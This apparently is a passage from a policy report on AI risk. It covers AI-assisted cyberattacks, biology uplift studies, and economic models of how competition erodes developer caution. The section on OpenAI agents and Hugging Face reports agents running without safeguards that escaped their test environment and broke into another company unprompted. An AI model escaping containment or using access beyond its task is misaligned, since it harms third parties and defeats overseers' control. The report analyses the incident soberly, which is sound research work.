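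Publishing a fix also shows attackers where the flaw was, so companies need to install it quickly. A Google analyst suggested that attackers may find it easier to have AI study published fixes than to look for unknown flaws, as Greig (2026) reports in *Google*. The security firm Recorded Future puts the average time attackers take to exploit a flaw at 24 hours in 2026, down from 72 hours in 2025, according to Carrier Management (2026). Meanwhile, companies' median time to fix a critical flaw rose from 32 days in 2024 to 43 days in 2025, according to Axios' *AI is breaking cybersecurity's patch playbook* (2026).

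A company that takes 43 days is exposed for 40 days if attackers need three days, and for 42 days if they need only one. Faster attackers add two days of exposure, while the companies' own slowdown added 11. This estimate is rough because it combines an average with a median from a different sample. Still, it suggests that slow defenders are a bigger problem than fast attackers. AI may help attackers more by letting one criminal attack many victims at once than by speeding up their attacks.

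### Flaws found, fixed and exploited in 2026

People are finding far more software flaws than before, mostly because of AI. According to KIberblick's *100.000 CVEs* (2026), the security firm VulnCheck had counted 100,222 flaws published in 2026 by November 13, compared with 48,150 in all of 2025 by a different count.

The number of flaws that attackers are known to exploit has grown much more slowly than the number of published flaws. In the first half of 2026, attackers newly exploited 495 flaws, 10% more than in the previous six months, while published flaws rose by 45% (Garrity, 2026, *State of Exploitation 1H-2026*). Cisco's researchers found that published flaws rose by 105% over a year, while additions to the US government's list of exploited flaws rose by 37% (Hinton, 2026, *Vulnerability Counts Doubled. Exploited Flaws Rose 37%, Talos Says*). Microsoft's October release covered 1,415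 flaws, of which attackers had exploited one.

Flaws found with AI don't seem to be unusually dangerous either. Of the 1,061 flaws that Garrity could attribute to AI-assisted discovery, attackers had exploited 14 (1.3%), about the same share as for flaws in general. But the sample includes only disclosed flaws, so it leaves out any that criminals found with AI and kept secret. Evidence of exploitation also often appears months after a flaw is published, so the 2026 figures may still rise.

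It is less clear how many of the new flaws have been fixed. In April 2026 Anthropic started Project Glasswing, which gives selected organisations access to its Mythos model to find flaws in important software. By November 2 its public ledger of flaws in open-source software listed 37,966 findings, but only 217 marked as fixed, according to VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026). Nearly 12,000 of the findings but only 15 of the fixes came in the previous two months. The maintainers of curl, a widely used program for transferring data, rejected 19 of 34 reports.

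These figures make the project look worse than it is. KIberblick's *Glasswing* (2026) notes that the ledger omits flaws that partners such as Microsoft and Cisco find in their own products and fix quietly. The whole project had verified at least 129,000 flaws by October, according to The Hacker News' *Anthropic Expands Claude Access for Vetted Cyber Teams* (2026). Anthropic's *Glasswing initial update* reports that the latest release from one partner, Palo Alto Networks, included over five times as many fixes as usual. Large companies can evidently handle a surge in reported flaws, but the often unpaid maintainers of open-source software are falling behind.

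### AI-assisted attacks and their damage

In November 2025, Anthropic disclosed that Chinese state-sponsored hackers had used Claude to attack about 30 organisations and had succeeded in a few cases. Anthropic estimated that Claude did 80–90% of the work. A year later, such attacks are no longer unusual. CISA, the American cybersecurity agency, has responded to "numerous" incidents in which attackers used AI agents against federal agencies, local governments and critical infrastructure (Greig, 2026, *CISA responding to 'numerous' AI attacks on federal, state agencies*). The FBI warns that one of these AI tools lets people with minimal technical skill attack many targets at once. Firms that help victims recover told Reuters they had seen 30% to 100% more breaches over the past month than a year earlier.

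Much less is known about the damage. CISA would not say how many federal agencies attackers had breached this way. Several US departments disclosed breaches that autumn, but officials have not attributed all of them to AI. Even the size of a breach can be very uncertain. Stevenson's *Timeline of major 2026 cyberattacks as threats surge* (2026) reports that hackers who broke into Canvas, an education platform, in April claimed to have data on 275 million people, but that public filings confirm only about 18,400. Some apparent attacks may not be attacks. CBS News' *"No indication" recent outages are related to coordinated cyberattacks, officials say* (2026) reports that officials saw no sign of a coordinated cyberattack after a series of network failures in November.

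There is therefore much stronger evidence that AI-assisted attacks are common than that they do severe harm. No published figure for an AI-assisted attack comes close to the cost of NotPetya, which would have to be ten times larger to reach the catastrophic level on the five-level scale. California's threshold of $1 billion is far lower than that level.

Leading AI companies expected the increase. On August 27, 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and dozens of others published an open letter warning of a "limited window" to strengthen defences, according to CBS News' *OpenAI, Anthropic, tech leaders warn of "limited window"* (2026). In the letter, OpenAI's *A call for collective action on cyber defense*, they predicted that AI-enabled attacks would become far more widespread and sophisticated within months. They asked governments to fund the defence of essential services, and AI companies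 to give defenders money, training and access to models. TechInformed's *OpenAI and 150 tech firms sign letter urging wider defensive AI access* notes that they set no deadlines, binding duties or sums. Many signatories also sell AI or security products, so they stand to gain if others follow their advice, but their forecast that attacks would become more common looks right so far.

### From a flaw to a hospital outage

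In October 2026 a cyberattack hit the Community Medical Center in Falls City, Nebraska. The emergency room stayed open, but the hospital sent critical patients elsewhere and staff worked on paper while it replaced its computers and network, according to DysruptionHub's *Cyberattack diverts critical patients from Community Medical Center in Nebraska* (2026). Nobody has publicly linked the attack to AI. An attack that starts from a software flaw typically goes through the steps below, and defenders can interrupt it at each of them:

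| Step | What can break the chain |
|---|---|
| Someone finds a flaw in widely used software | The maker finds it first and publishes a fix |
| Attackers work out how to exploit it | The hospital installs the fix, or disconnects the machine until it can |
| They get into one machine | Monitoring detects them and staff isolate the machine |
| They move through the network | Separate networks keep them away from patient records and scanners |
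| They lock the hospital's systems | Staff restore the systems from backups that the attackers can't reach |
| Care is delayed | Staff have practised working on paper, and nearby hospitals have room |

Some of these steps leave defenders very little time. Axios reports that one attacker worked out how to exploit a critical flaw just nine hours after it became public. In 2025 criminals who had got into one machine took an average of 29 minutes to start moving through the victim's systems, according to figures Stevenson cites from the security firm CrowdStrike. Garrity found that attackers had exploited 23% of the flaws in his count on or before the day the flaws were published, so hospitals can't rely on fixes alone. The last two measures in the table work however the attackers got in. They also help when a system fails by accident, which is why CISA's acting director urged organisations to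 prepare for outages of every kind, as Starks (2026) reports in *Cyberattack or no, parade of tech outages highlight need for resilient systems*.

Hospital outages kill people. Claire McGlave, Hannah Neprash and Sayeh Nikpay compared American hospitals hit by ransomware, which locks a victim's files until it pays, with hospitals that were not. They estimated that the attacks killed between 42 and 67 patients on Medicare, the public insurance scheme mainly for older people, from 2016 to 2021. That is a terrible toll but far from a million deaths. To kill that many people, attackers would probably have to disable power or water across a large area for a long time. Analysts who doubt that AI could carry out an attack on a whole society say that warnings of one are usually vague hypotheticals, according to ABC News' *What are the top threats posed by AI* (2026). Attackers could most plausibly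 do so much harm through software that thousands of hospitals or utilities share, because one flaw could disrupt them all at once.

### OpenAI's agents and Hugging Face

OpenAI agents running without their usual safeguards escaped their test environment and broke into Hugging Face, though nobody had told them to attack another company. About 700 agents took part, according to outside investigators cited by TechInformed. Carrier Management, citing Bloomberg, reports that the intrusion took hours and would probably have taken a person weeks.

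The incident is evidence against associating uncontrolled AI only with superintelligence. Present-day agents had the capability needed for the intrusion, which would not have happened without them. The incident fits the kind of conduct in California's definition of a catastrophic risk but falls short on damage, since no one has reported deaths or a loss anywhere near $1 billion.

The missing safeguards make the case less worrying for ordinary users, who don't get models without them. That is less reassuring for open-weight models, because anyone who downloads one can try to remove its safeguards. Krystal Jackson of the Institute for Security and Technology told ABC News that vague instructions might next time lead a group of agents to attack hospitals. That is possible, but these agents broke into Hugging Face while trying to complete a test, and a similar attack on a hospital would have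 to be connected to the agents' task in some way. The incident shows that present-day agents can do serious things nobody asked for, but it is much weaker evidence that they could keep going once people tried to stop them.

### Whether models help novices with biology

For biological weapons, the central question is how much a model helps someone who lacks the skills to make them. Early studies tested this with written questions. In January 2024, OpenAI asked 50 biologists with doctorates and 50 students about the stages of creating a biological threat. Half of each group could use GPT-4 and the internet, and the other half could use only the internet. Participants with GPT-4 scored higher on accuracy, by 0.88 points out of ten among the biologists and 0.25 among the students, but neither difference was statistically significant.

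Later models helped much more with written work. In a small trial that Anthropic published in 2025, participants had two days to write a plan, and those with Claude Opus 4 scored 63% on average, compared with 25% for those with only the internet. A February 2026 study, *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, gave novices difficult biology problems to solve on a computer. Those with language models were about four times as accurate as those without, and on three of four tests they also beat experts who had only the internet.

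*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026), a randomised trial with 153 novices in a real laboratory, provides the best evidence about practical skill. Participants attempted tasks that mimic part of the work of producing a virus, either with language models or with the internet alone. About four people with models (5.2%) completed the core tasks, compared with about five without (6.6%). With so few successes, the trial could easily have missed a modest effect. Participants with models did slightly better on four of the five individual tasks. Pooling the results, the researchers estimated that models made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range of 0.74 to 2.62.

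By mid-2025, models greatly improved novices' answers to questions but helped them little, if at all, with laboratory work. An attacker also needs materials, specialised equipment and tacit knowledge, which people acquire through practice rather than reading. The Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo had money and trained scientists in the early 1990s, but its attempts to use biological weapons are not known to have killed anyone.

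These results favour Carlini over Transformer on novices, though the models in the laboratory trial are now more than a year old. They hardly test Transformer's case of a malicious expert, who already has the practical skill. Even a small increase in risk could matter, because a pandemic could kill so many people. Suppose, for illustration, that the yearly chance of an attack that kills 10 million people is one in 10,000. If AI made such an attack 1.4 times as likely, that would add 400 expected deaths a year.

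### Resilience or restriction

Governments could try to keep dangerous models away from attackers, or make society better able to withstand attacks. In a May 2026 essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, Kapoor and Narayanan argue that they should put most of their effort into resilience:

1. Attackers don't have to wait for organisations to adopt AI, so the danger depends on the balance between attack and defence.
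2. Restriction has no physical bottleneck to rely on. Nuclear weapons need enriched uranium, which is hard to get, but the main techniques for building AI are widely known.
3. Restriction therefore buys a few months at most. To buy more, governments would have to control open-weight models and perhaps research, at a growing cost to people who have done nothing wrong.
4. Resilience has worked before. People defended the early internet against worms with better software and faster fixes, without restricting access to computers.
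5. Resilience protects people whether or not an attack involves AI. In biology, for example, companies can screen orders for synthetic genetic material.

Kapoor and Narayanan accept that schools, hospitals, power grids and small government agencies face real risk during the transition, and that the US government has been bad at the patient policymaking that resilience requires.

The fourth premise is the most doubtful. Kapoor and Narayanan point out that automated tools have long been "superhuman" at finding flaws, and that defenders benefited from them. But those tools mostly found flaws, while the AI agents that attackers used in 2026 can carry out much of an attack. The analogy is also weaker for biology, because a software company can send a fix to millions of computers overnight and nobody can do the same for human bodies.

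In *The Big Question Lurking Beneath the AI Debate*, the journalist Derek Thompson (2026) is less confident that AI will follow the pattern of earlier technologies. He admires the original argument that AI is a normal technology but asks what happens if it is wrong. Cars changed the world, he writes, but they "did not transform themselves into fighter jets and coronaviruses". He can understand a plan to treat AI as abnormal and to stop companies from selling products that are too dangerous. Kapoor and Narayanan interpret him as supporting extraordinary restrictions but complain that he doesn't specify which ones.

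Thompson worries partly that AI might rapidly improve itself into a superintelligence, which is outside the scope of this report. But he also worries that models may acquire dangerous abilities their developers did not foresee, which doesn't require superintelligence. This second worry is a good reason to test each new model before release, but a weaker reason to give up on resilience, since a hospital's backups are useful even if nobody predicted the attack.

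### How much time restriction buys

Epoch AI, a research group, estimated in October 2026 that open-weight models were six to seven months behind the best closed models in cybersecurity (*Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*). Six months is about four times the 43 days a typical company takes to fix a critical flaw, so the delay could be very valuable to defenders who use it.

Anthropic gave defenders access to Mythos through Project Glasswing on April 7, 2026. If open-weight models caught up after six or seven months, that head start ended in October or early November, shortly before the recovery firms reported their surge in breaches. The timing doesn't show that open-weight models caused the surge. By the end of the head start, the big software companies had fixed a great deal, but much of the open-source backlog remained. Restricting access gave defenders time, and those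 with the most staff and money used it best. A short delay therefore works best alongside spending on resilience, and Kapoor and Narayanan accept that early access for defenders can help. A much longer delay would require stopping the release of open-weight models, but the best of them come from China, where American law can't prevent their release.

In biology, six months is long enough to tighten the screening of orders but probably not to prepare a country for an unknown pathogen. The strongest case for restriction may be for a narrower kind whose benefit doesn't end when rivals catch up. In *Deep Ignorance* (2025), Kyle O'Brien and colleagues removed text about dangerous biology from the training data of open-weight models. The removal hardly affected the models' other abilities, and even considerable further training didn't give them the missing knowledge. However, they could still use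 dangerous information supplied in a prompt, and the method protects the public only if every developer of a capable open-weight model adopts it.

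## Why competition can make developers less careful

Removing dangerous biology from a model's training data takes time and money, and a developer that does it alone may lose customers to one that doesn't. The same is true of most precautions. Rival developers may therefore all release products sooner and with less testing than any of them would choose if the others held back.

### Three conditions for a harmful race

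Competition makes developers less careful when three conditions hold together:

1. Being first pays.
2. Care costs time.
3. Part of the damage falls on others.

None of these mentions superintelligence. Two firms that sell customer service chatbots could meet all three.

*AI Safety and Competition* (Choi, Jeon and Menicucci, 2026) gives several reasons why being first might be an advantage in AI. Users' prompts and corrections help a firm improve its model, a better model helps its engineers build the next one, and customers are reluctant to leave an assistant that has learned their habits. But the first firm doesn't always win. Google entered the search market years after the earliest search engines and still took most of it.

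The second condition usually holds for testing before release. As the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) notes, a developer that delays a model for extra tests risks losing market share to less cautious competitors. The condition fails when care saves time, for example because a flaw is much quicker to fix before release than after.

The third condition is an externality. According to the same report, developers have less reason to invest in safety when such harms are diffuse, delayed or hard to trace.

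### A firm decides whether to finish its tests

Suppose a firm can release a new model now or finish testing it first. Skipping the remaining tests wins it $50 million in sales that would otherwise go to rivals, but adds a 2% chance of an accident that does $5 billion of harm to the public. The expected harm is 2% of $5 billion, or $100 million, twice what the firm gains.

The firm's choice depends on how much of the harm it has to pay for. If it bears 10%, it expects to pay $10 million, so it expects to gain $40 million overall by skipping the tests. If it bears more than half, it expects to pay over $50 million, so it finishes the tests. In general, a firm that cares only about profit skips the tests when G > k × p × D, where G is the extra sales, k is the share of the harm the firm bears, p is the added chance of an accident and D is the harm the accident does. A share as low as 10% is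 quite possible even under strict laws, because a firm with assets of $500 million can't pay more than a tenth of $5 billion in harm.

Now suppose there are two such firms, each bearing 10% of the harm from its own accidents. If both skip their tests, neither takes any sales from the other. The first firm's expected gains, in millions of dollars, are:

| | Rival finishes its tests | Rival skips its tests |
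|---|---|---|
| Firm finishes its tests | 0 | −50 |
| Firm skips its tests | +40 | −10 |

Each firm is better off skipping testing whatever its rival does, so both skip it. Each then expects to lose $10 million, although neither would have lost anything if both had tested. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma. The public does much worse than either firm, since it faces $200 million of expected harm.

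Making firms pay for all the harm they cause would solve the problem when the prize is $50 million, but not when it is $200 million. A firm that has to pay for the whole accident expects to pay $100 million, so it would still skip the tests to win $200 million. That $200 million is only a transfer between firms, because the customers would otherwise have bought a similar product from a rival. Society bears $100 million of expected harm and gains nothing. To deter the firm with penalties alone, a court would have to charge it more than $10 billion for a $5 billion accident. A rule that makes both firms finish their tests works better, because neither then loses sales to the other by testing.

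Choi and colleagues analyse a similar decision in more detail. In their model, each of two firms chooses whether to release a product of uncertain safety at once or test it first, and a firm that releases before its rival keeps more than half the market. If the product turns out to be unsafe, the firm withdraws it and pays for part of the harm. The first-mover advantage can make both firms release early even when they would earn more in total by waiting.

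In this model, liability set at the right level makes the firms' joint interests match society's. But it doesn't stop each firm from wanting to get ahead of the other, so both may still release too early. The right level is less than the full harm, because a firm doesn't receive all the benefits of its product. If customers gain as much as the firm earns, the firm should pay for half the harm.

Competition can also make firms wait too long. If the two products are likely to share flaws, and tests reveal little, each firm may wait for the other to release first and learn from its accidents. Firms in this model compete for market share, and an accident costs a firm only its liability. Both results therefore apply to ordinary products, and Choi and colleagues suggest driverless cars as another example.

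### How much safety rivals give up

Most other formal models of AI races assume a much larger prize and a much worse disaster. In the best known, Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*, imagine n teams competing to build the first powerful AI. The model has five parts:

- Each team has a capability c, which chance sets somewhere between 0 and μ. A large μ means that skill matters more than cutting corners.
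- Each team chooses a level of safety s, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety).
- The team with the highest value of c − s wins, so precautions slow a team down.
- The winner's AI works with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster.
- A team's payoff is 1 if its own AI works, 0 if there is a disaster, and 1 − e if a rival's AI works. The number e is the teams' enmity. At 0 they don't mind losing, and at 1 a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

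Armstrong and colleagues look for a Nash equilibrium, a set of choices from which no team can gain by changing its own choice alone. In the simplest case, no team knows anybody's capability, including its own. If a team lowers its safety by a tiny amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/μ. Beating a rival is worth s × e to the team, because it gains e only if the AI works, so the expected gain from the cut is εse/μ. But the team already had a 1/n chance of winning, and the cut makes disaster more likely by ε if it wins, for an expected loss of ε/n. Teams stop cutting when the gain equals the loss, which happens at s = μ/(en). The chance of disaster is then 1 − μ/(en), or zero if μ is at least en.

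More teams and more enmity both increase the danger in this formula. Information also matters, as the formulas for the three cases show when μ is 2:

| Teams | Enmity | Nobody knows any capability | Each team knows its own | Everyone knows everyone's |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.5 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| 2 | 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 5 | 0.5 | 20% | 44% | 45% |
| 5 | 1 | 60% | 67% | 67% |

A team that knows it is weak cuts corners to have any chance, and a leader that sees a rival close behind cuts corners to stay ahead. Ignorance is therefore always safest in this model. (There is an exception to the effect of numbers. If each team knows only its own capability, and skill matters a great deal, adding teams reduces the danger because the winner is less likely to be a weak team taking risks.)

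Later work partly reversed the finding about information. Armstrong and colleagues assume that the highest score always wins, so even a tiny lead is decisive. *Uncertainty, information, and risk in international technology races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) allows for luck, so a lead only improves the chance of winning. When two states in this model learn each other's capabilities, they may find that they are close and cut safety drastically, or that they are far apart and compete less. Unless small leads nearly decide the race, the second effect is stronger, and public knowledge of capabilities is less dangerous than private knowledge.

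The basic result of Armstrong and colleagues still holds when the prize is market share. Enmity then measures how much business a firm loses when a rival gets there first, and Armstrong and colleagues note that their model fits other races with a large advantage to the winner. Firms are probably less careful when the risk is an ordinary accident instead of a disaster, because the winner may keep most of its profits afterward. In the original model, a team gains little by winning a race in which everyone is reckless, because the AI will probably destroy the prize. The effect of information is more likely to match what Emery-Xu and colleagues found, since small leads are less decisive when customers can switch to a better model next month. The percentages don't carry over, because nobody has measured μ or e for real firms.

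### Selling products during the race

A model of a single race for one prize leaves out the money that developers earn on the way. *To regulate or not* (The Anh Han and colleagues, 2019) includes it by modelling the race as a game with many rounds. *Artificial Intelligence Development Races in Heterogeneous Settings* (Cimpeanu, Santos and colleagues, 2020) sets out the rules. In each round, a developer chooses either to pay for safety or to be unsafe and move faster. Two developers share the round's sales in proportion to their speed, but customers may find out that a developer is unsafe and refuse to buy. The first to finish wins a large prize, but an unsafe winner risks a disaster that wipes out everything it has earned. Domingos and Han later had people play a two-company version in a laboratory.

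When the final prize is far larger than the income from sales, developers can face something like a prisoner's dilemma, in which they tend to choose speed although safety would be better for all of them. This happens when the risk of disaster is between 1 − 1/s and 1 − 1/(3s), where s is how many times as fast unsafe developers are as safe ones. If skipping safety makes developers 50% faster, the range is 33% to 78%. At lower risks, developers do better as a group by taking the risk, and at higher risks the danger is enough to make them careful.

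In the market-share version of the game, the final prize is so distant that only sales matter. The result then depends on whether customers find out that a developer is unsafe. Cimpeanu and colleagues use an example in which a round's sales are worth 4, precautions cost 1 and unsafe developers are again 50% faster. Their payoffs imply that if customers never find out, the dilemma remains for risks between 50% and about 64%. If customers find out half the time, developers tend to choose safety at any level of risk, even below 33%, where both would earn more by being unsafe.

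Han's result therefore holds for market share only when carelessness is hard to detect. The caution that looks excessive in the last case may not be excessive in practice, because a disaster in this game harms only the developers that took the risk. An ordinary accident that hurts the public could justify precautions that both developers would rather skip.

### When rivals slow down together

Two rivals who would both lose everything in a disaster have a reason to restrain themselves. In *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) study when that reason is strong enough to make government intervention unnecessary. In their model, two firms can change speed at any time, from a complete pause (0) to full speed (1), while safety research advances at a fixed speed g between 0 and 1. If the leading firm gets ahead of safety research, a disaster may happen at any moment and permanently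 end both firms' profits. A firm's own progress raises its profits at a rate α, and its rival's progress lowers them at a smaller rate β.

Suppose that both firms are exactly level with safety research. By racing instead of keeping to its pace, both would make their profits grow faster, by (1 − g)(α − β). There are three possibilities, depending on how this compares with the rate at which racing brings disaster:

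- If the disaster rate is below (1 − g)(α − β), the extra growth is worth the danger and the firms can't sustain a slower pace.
- If it is above (1 − g)α, permanent racing is no longer an equilibrium, because even a firm whose rival never slows down gains by pausing briefly.
- If it is between the two, each firm slows down if it expects the other to, and races if it expects a race.

In one of the paper's examples, α is 2, β is 1 and g is one half, which puts the cutoffs at 0.5 and 1. The disaster rate is 0.9, which lies between the cutoffs, so both outcomes are possible and which one occurs depends on expectations. Faster safety research and more patient firms make restraint easier.

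Secrecy makes a slower pace harder to sustain, because AI developers often use stronger models internally than the ones they sell, and a firm could break an agreement long before its rival noticed. In the middle range, the firms can keep to a slower pace only if this delay is short enough, so an outside evaluator who can see internal models would help. But the companion paper, *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026), finds that better monitoring can also backfire. In its model, a firm can stop only once, and permanently. If trust between the firms is moderate, quickly seeing whether a rival has stopped can tempt each firm to wait for the other to go first.

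These hopeful results mostly don't apply to ordinary accidents. If one firm pays a fine while its rival keeps selling, the firms have little shared loss to fear, as in the low-risk case, where they race. An accident so bad that governments shut down the whole industry would be closer to the disaster in the model, and the prospect of one might make the firms cautious in advance.

Even the risk of a catastrophe that would harm every developer may not restrain any of them. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) argues that such a risk appears in every rival's payoff and so cancels out when they decide how soon to deploy, which would mean that a larger catastrophe deters them no more than a smaller one. Fudenberg and Koh disagree, which shows how much the conclusion depends on how a model represents the disaster, but neither paper gives a reason to expect ordinary accidents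 to restrain a race.

### More competitors, or one that holds back

In *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026) find that when firms have to divide limited resources between speed and safety, each puts a larger share into speed as more firms enter. Above a critical number of firms, they keep racing even though they expect AGI to do them more harm than good. Dziuda explains in UChicago Harris (2026) that a catastrophe would hit a firm whether or not it took part, so it may as well take part and hope to win.

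The first finding also applies when firms compete for market share, as long as being first is valuable enough. Ordinary accidents don't fit the second finding, because a firm can usually avoid harm from a rival's accident by staying out of the market. It would race only if it expected to profit, though its racing could still leave the public worse off.

The model also implies that the effect of limiting firms' resources depends on how many firms there are. Giving each firm more resources can reduce the danger when there are few firms, because they spend some of those resources on safety, but it increases the danger when there are many. Mergers would reduce the number of firms but would also concentrate power in those that remained.

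Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues find that if one firm credibly commits to a slower, safer approach, its rivals slow down too. Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, estimates how much such restraint would reduce the risk. In his main scenario, three labs each put half their computing power into making models more capable, and the chance of catastrophe is 75%, an assumption taken from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. If one lab cuts its share to the level that would be best for all three together, its rivals cut theirs only from 50% to 35%, and the chance of catastrophe falls to 57%. If a common rule binds all three labs to that level, the chance falls to 6%, so one lab's restraint achieves 27% of the reduction that the common rule does.

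Gan's labs race for two reasons. Each wants the commercial prize, and each considers only a third of the danger it creates, because the other two labs bear the rest. If every lab considered all the danger from its own research, the chance of catastrophe would still be 33%, compared with 6% under a common rule, because the labs would still be competing for the prize. As with the $200 million prize, full liability doesn't stop firms from taking risks to win each other's customers.

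Requiring more safety work also has a limited effect in the model if labs can still choose their speed. When Gan raises the share of computing power that every lab spends on safety from 5% to 25%, the labs respond by putting 75% into research instead of 50%, so the chance of catastrophe falls only to about 54%. Another way to end the race would be for every lab to publish its findings about capabilities at once, so that nobody could get ahead. Gan notes that this would also help foreign rivals, and it could give attackers the abilities described in the previous section.

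None of these percentages is evidence about present-day AI. Gan's scenario ends with a system that surpasses human scientists in every field, which is superintelligence or close to it, and the catastrophe destroys every lab's future profits. But his conclusion about restraint doesn't depend on that scenario. Suppose three firms face the release decision above, and each adds $100 million of expected harm by skipping its tests. If one firm decides to finish its tests while the other two skip theirs, the expected harm falls from $300 million to $200 million, a third of the reduction that a common rule would achieve. The careful firm also loses sales, which makes it less likely to stick to its decision.

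### When competition rewards care

All these models depend on assumptions about what customers want, and customers often want products that work safely. A hospital choosing between two diagnostic programs has good reason to prefer the one that makes fewer mistakes. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) models a market in which one company supplies a language model and several others compete to sell products built on it. Competition generally makes the sellers invest more in safety than would maximise the industry's profits. The supplier may invest too little, because it doesn't receive the full value of the safety it provides.

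This is a serious objection to the idea that competition always leads to carelessness, but it is strongest when the customer is also the person at risk. The women and children in the Grok images were not using the image tool, and some of the people who were using it wanted images that a safer product would have refused to make. In such cases, competition for customers can reward the less careful developer.

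Liability and reputation can protect outsiders too. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) lists liability, coordination and the benefits of reliable systems among the things that can stop competition from reducing safety. A firm may lose more from a damaged reputation than from a court judgment. If an accident would also cost the firm in the release example $2.5 billion in future sales, the 2% risk adds $50 million in expected losses to the $10 million in expected liability. The $60 million total is more than the $50 million the firm would gain by skipping the tests, so it finishes them.

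Reputation and liability can only restrain a developer if people know whose product caused the accident. The AI developer is unknown in more than a third of recent incidents (see the section on counting harms). A firm close to bankruptcy also has little to lose from a lawsuit or a bad name. Reputation and liability should therefore restrain a large company that sells medical software much more than a small one whose tools anonymous criminals use for fraud.

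Another objection is that the "race" is partly rhetoric. A company can say it has no choice but to hurry as an excuse for doing what it wanted to do anyway, and as an argument against regulation. *The AI race is not a prisoner's dilemma* disputes the most common version of the argument, that somebody worse will build the technology if we don't. In a true prisoner's dilemma, a firm gains by hurrying even if its rivals are careful. If a firm would rather be careful whenever its rivals are, as in the middle range of Fudenberg and Koh's model, the problem is trust, and a credible agreement could solve it.

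Talk of a race may help to cause one. Choi and colleagues find cases in which both firms would wait if each expected the other to wait, but both release early for fear of missing out. In such cases, a false rumour that a rival is about to release could make a firm cancel its own tests. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* mostly uses the word "competition" because of concerns about encouraging a race.

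## What competition has done in practice to safety and investment

### People playing an AI race

Formal models make assumptions about how rivals behave, and experiments can test those assumptions. Fernández Domingos and Han (2026), in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, recruited people online and paired them as rival technology companies. In each round, both players chose at the same time whether to develop safely or unsafely. Developing safely moved a player forward one step, and developing unsafely moved them one and a half. Unsafe development also earned more points. A player who developed unsafely against a safe rival earned 2.4 points, and the rival earned 0.6.

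The game lasted at least five rounds and then had a 20% chance of ending after each further round. Whoever was ahead at the end won 100 points but could suffer a setback and lose everything. The chance of a setback was a fixed maximum (10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the group) multiplied by the share of rounds in which the winner had been unsafe.

The researchers had registered two main predictions in advance. They expected people to play more safely when the maximum risk was 90% than when it was 60%, and people's willingness to take risks, measured in a separate task, to predict their choices. Neither prediction held. The rules of the game may explain why the first one failed. If one player is always safe and the other is unsafe in just one round out of nine, the second player finishes half a step ahead and wins the whole prize. The chance of losing it is about 7% when the maximum is 60%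 and 10% when the maximum is 90%, so a single unsafe round was worth the risk in both cases.

Fernández Domingos and Han then looked for other patterns in 2,888 decisions by 338 people. Among players who were level with their rival and had just played safe, the odds of an unsafe choice were almost twice as high if the rival had just been unsafe. The evidence that falling behind makes people less safe is weaker. When both players had just been safe, each step behind raised the odds of an unsafe choice by about a third in one of the two full versions of the analysis, but in the other the effect was smaller and not statistically significant. For someone who had just been unsafe against a safe rival, the estimated effect was slightly in the opposite direction. The finding that people copy an unsafe rival is better supported, but it still needs to be tested in a new experiment, because the researchers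 found it only after their own predictions had failed.

A game like this can't show how often real firms cut corners. An unsafe player could hurt only himself and had no regulator, customers or lawyers to worry about. Players also saw each other's choices after every round, whereas an AI company mostly sees its rivals' release dates. The game does suggest that people who aren't especially drawn to risk may abandon caution because a rival has. If managers are similar, the effect should be easiest to find around a rival's launch.

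### Hurried tests and late documents

OpenAI launched its model GPT-4o on May 13, 2024, the day before Google's annual developer conference. In July, The Washington Post reported that staff had felt pressured to finish the safety tests in about a week, and that the company had planned the launch party before it knew the results. OpenAI said the launch had been stressful but that the company had not cut corners. The Raine family's lawsuit alleges that OpenAI moved the launch up to beat Google, and the date is consistent with that allegation but doesn't prove it.

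GPT-4o is also the model at issue in many of the lawsuits over suicides and delusions. Even if OpenAI rushed the release because of Google, the rush contributed to those harms only if more testing would have revealed the problem. OpenAI's safety framework at the time focused on cyberattacks, weapons, persuasion and autonomy. Several more weeks of the same tests might not have shown how the model would respond to a distressed teenager over several months.

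In April 2025 OpenAI released an update that made GPT-4o much more flattering, and withdrew it within days. The company later admitted that it had released the update because users in trials liked it, even though some expert testers had felt the model's behaviour was slightly off. The cause here looks like competition for users' approval, which would continue even if no company cared about being first.

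The same month, the Financial Times reported that OpenAI was giving some testers only days with a new model, whereas GPT-4's testers had six months. The paper's sources blamed competition. OpenAI replied that automation had made its testing more efficient, which could be true, since computers can run some tests much faster than people can. Nobody has traced a particular injury to the shorter schedule.

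The evidence from late safety documents is weaker still. Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro in March 2025 and published a safety report about three weeks later. xAI took over a month to publish one for Grok 4. A late report may mean the company tested late, or only that it wrote up the results late. Neither company blamed a rival, and no known harm resulted from either delay. The main problem is that people are using the model before outsiders can check its safety.

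### Promises that depend on rivals

Some companies say that their precautions depend on what competitors do. OpenAI's framework, adopted in April 2025, allows it to relax its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must first confirm that the risks have changed, announce the decision, and judge that relaxing the requirements would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. In February 2026 Anthropic dropped a promise to stop training more capable models whenever its safeguards fell short. Jared Kaplan, its chief science officer, told *Time* that it made little sense for Anthropic alone to bind itself while competitors pressed ahead.

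Competition clearly contributed to both changes, because the companies themselves give it as the reason. Their reasoning is sensible for any one company, since a second dangerous model may add little risk if a rival already sells one. But several developers can take such steps in turn, each correctly saying that its own step adds little risk, and all end up with weaker safeguards than any of them wanted. Both changes are evidence of competitive pressure, but no publicly known harm has resulted from either so far.

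### The warnings before the Hugging Face incident

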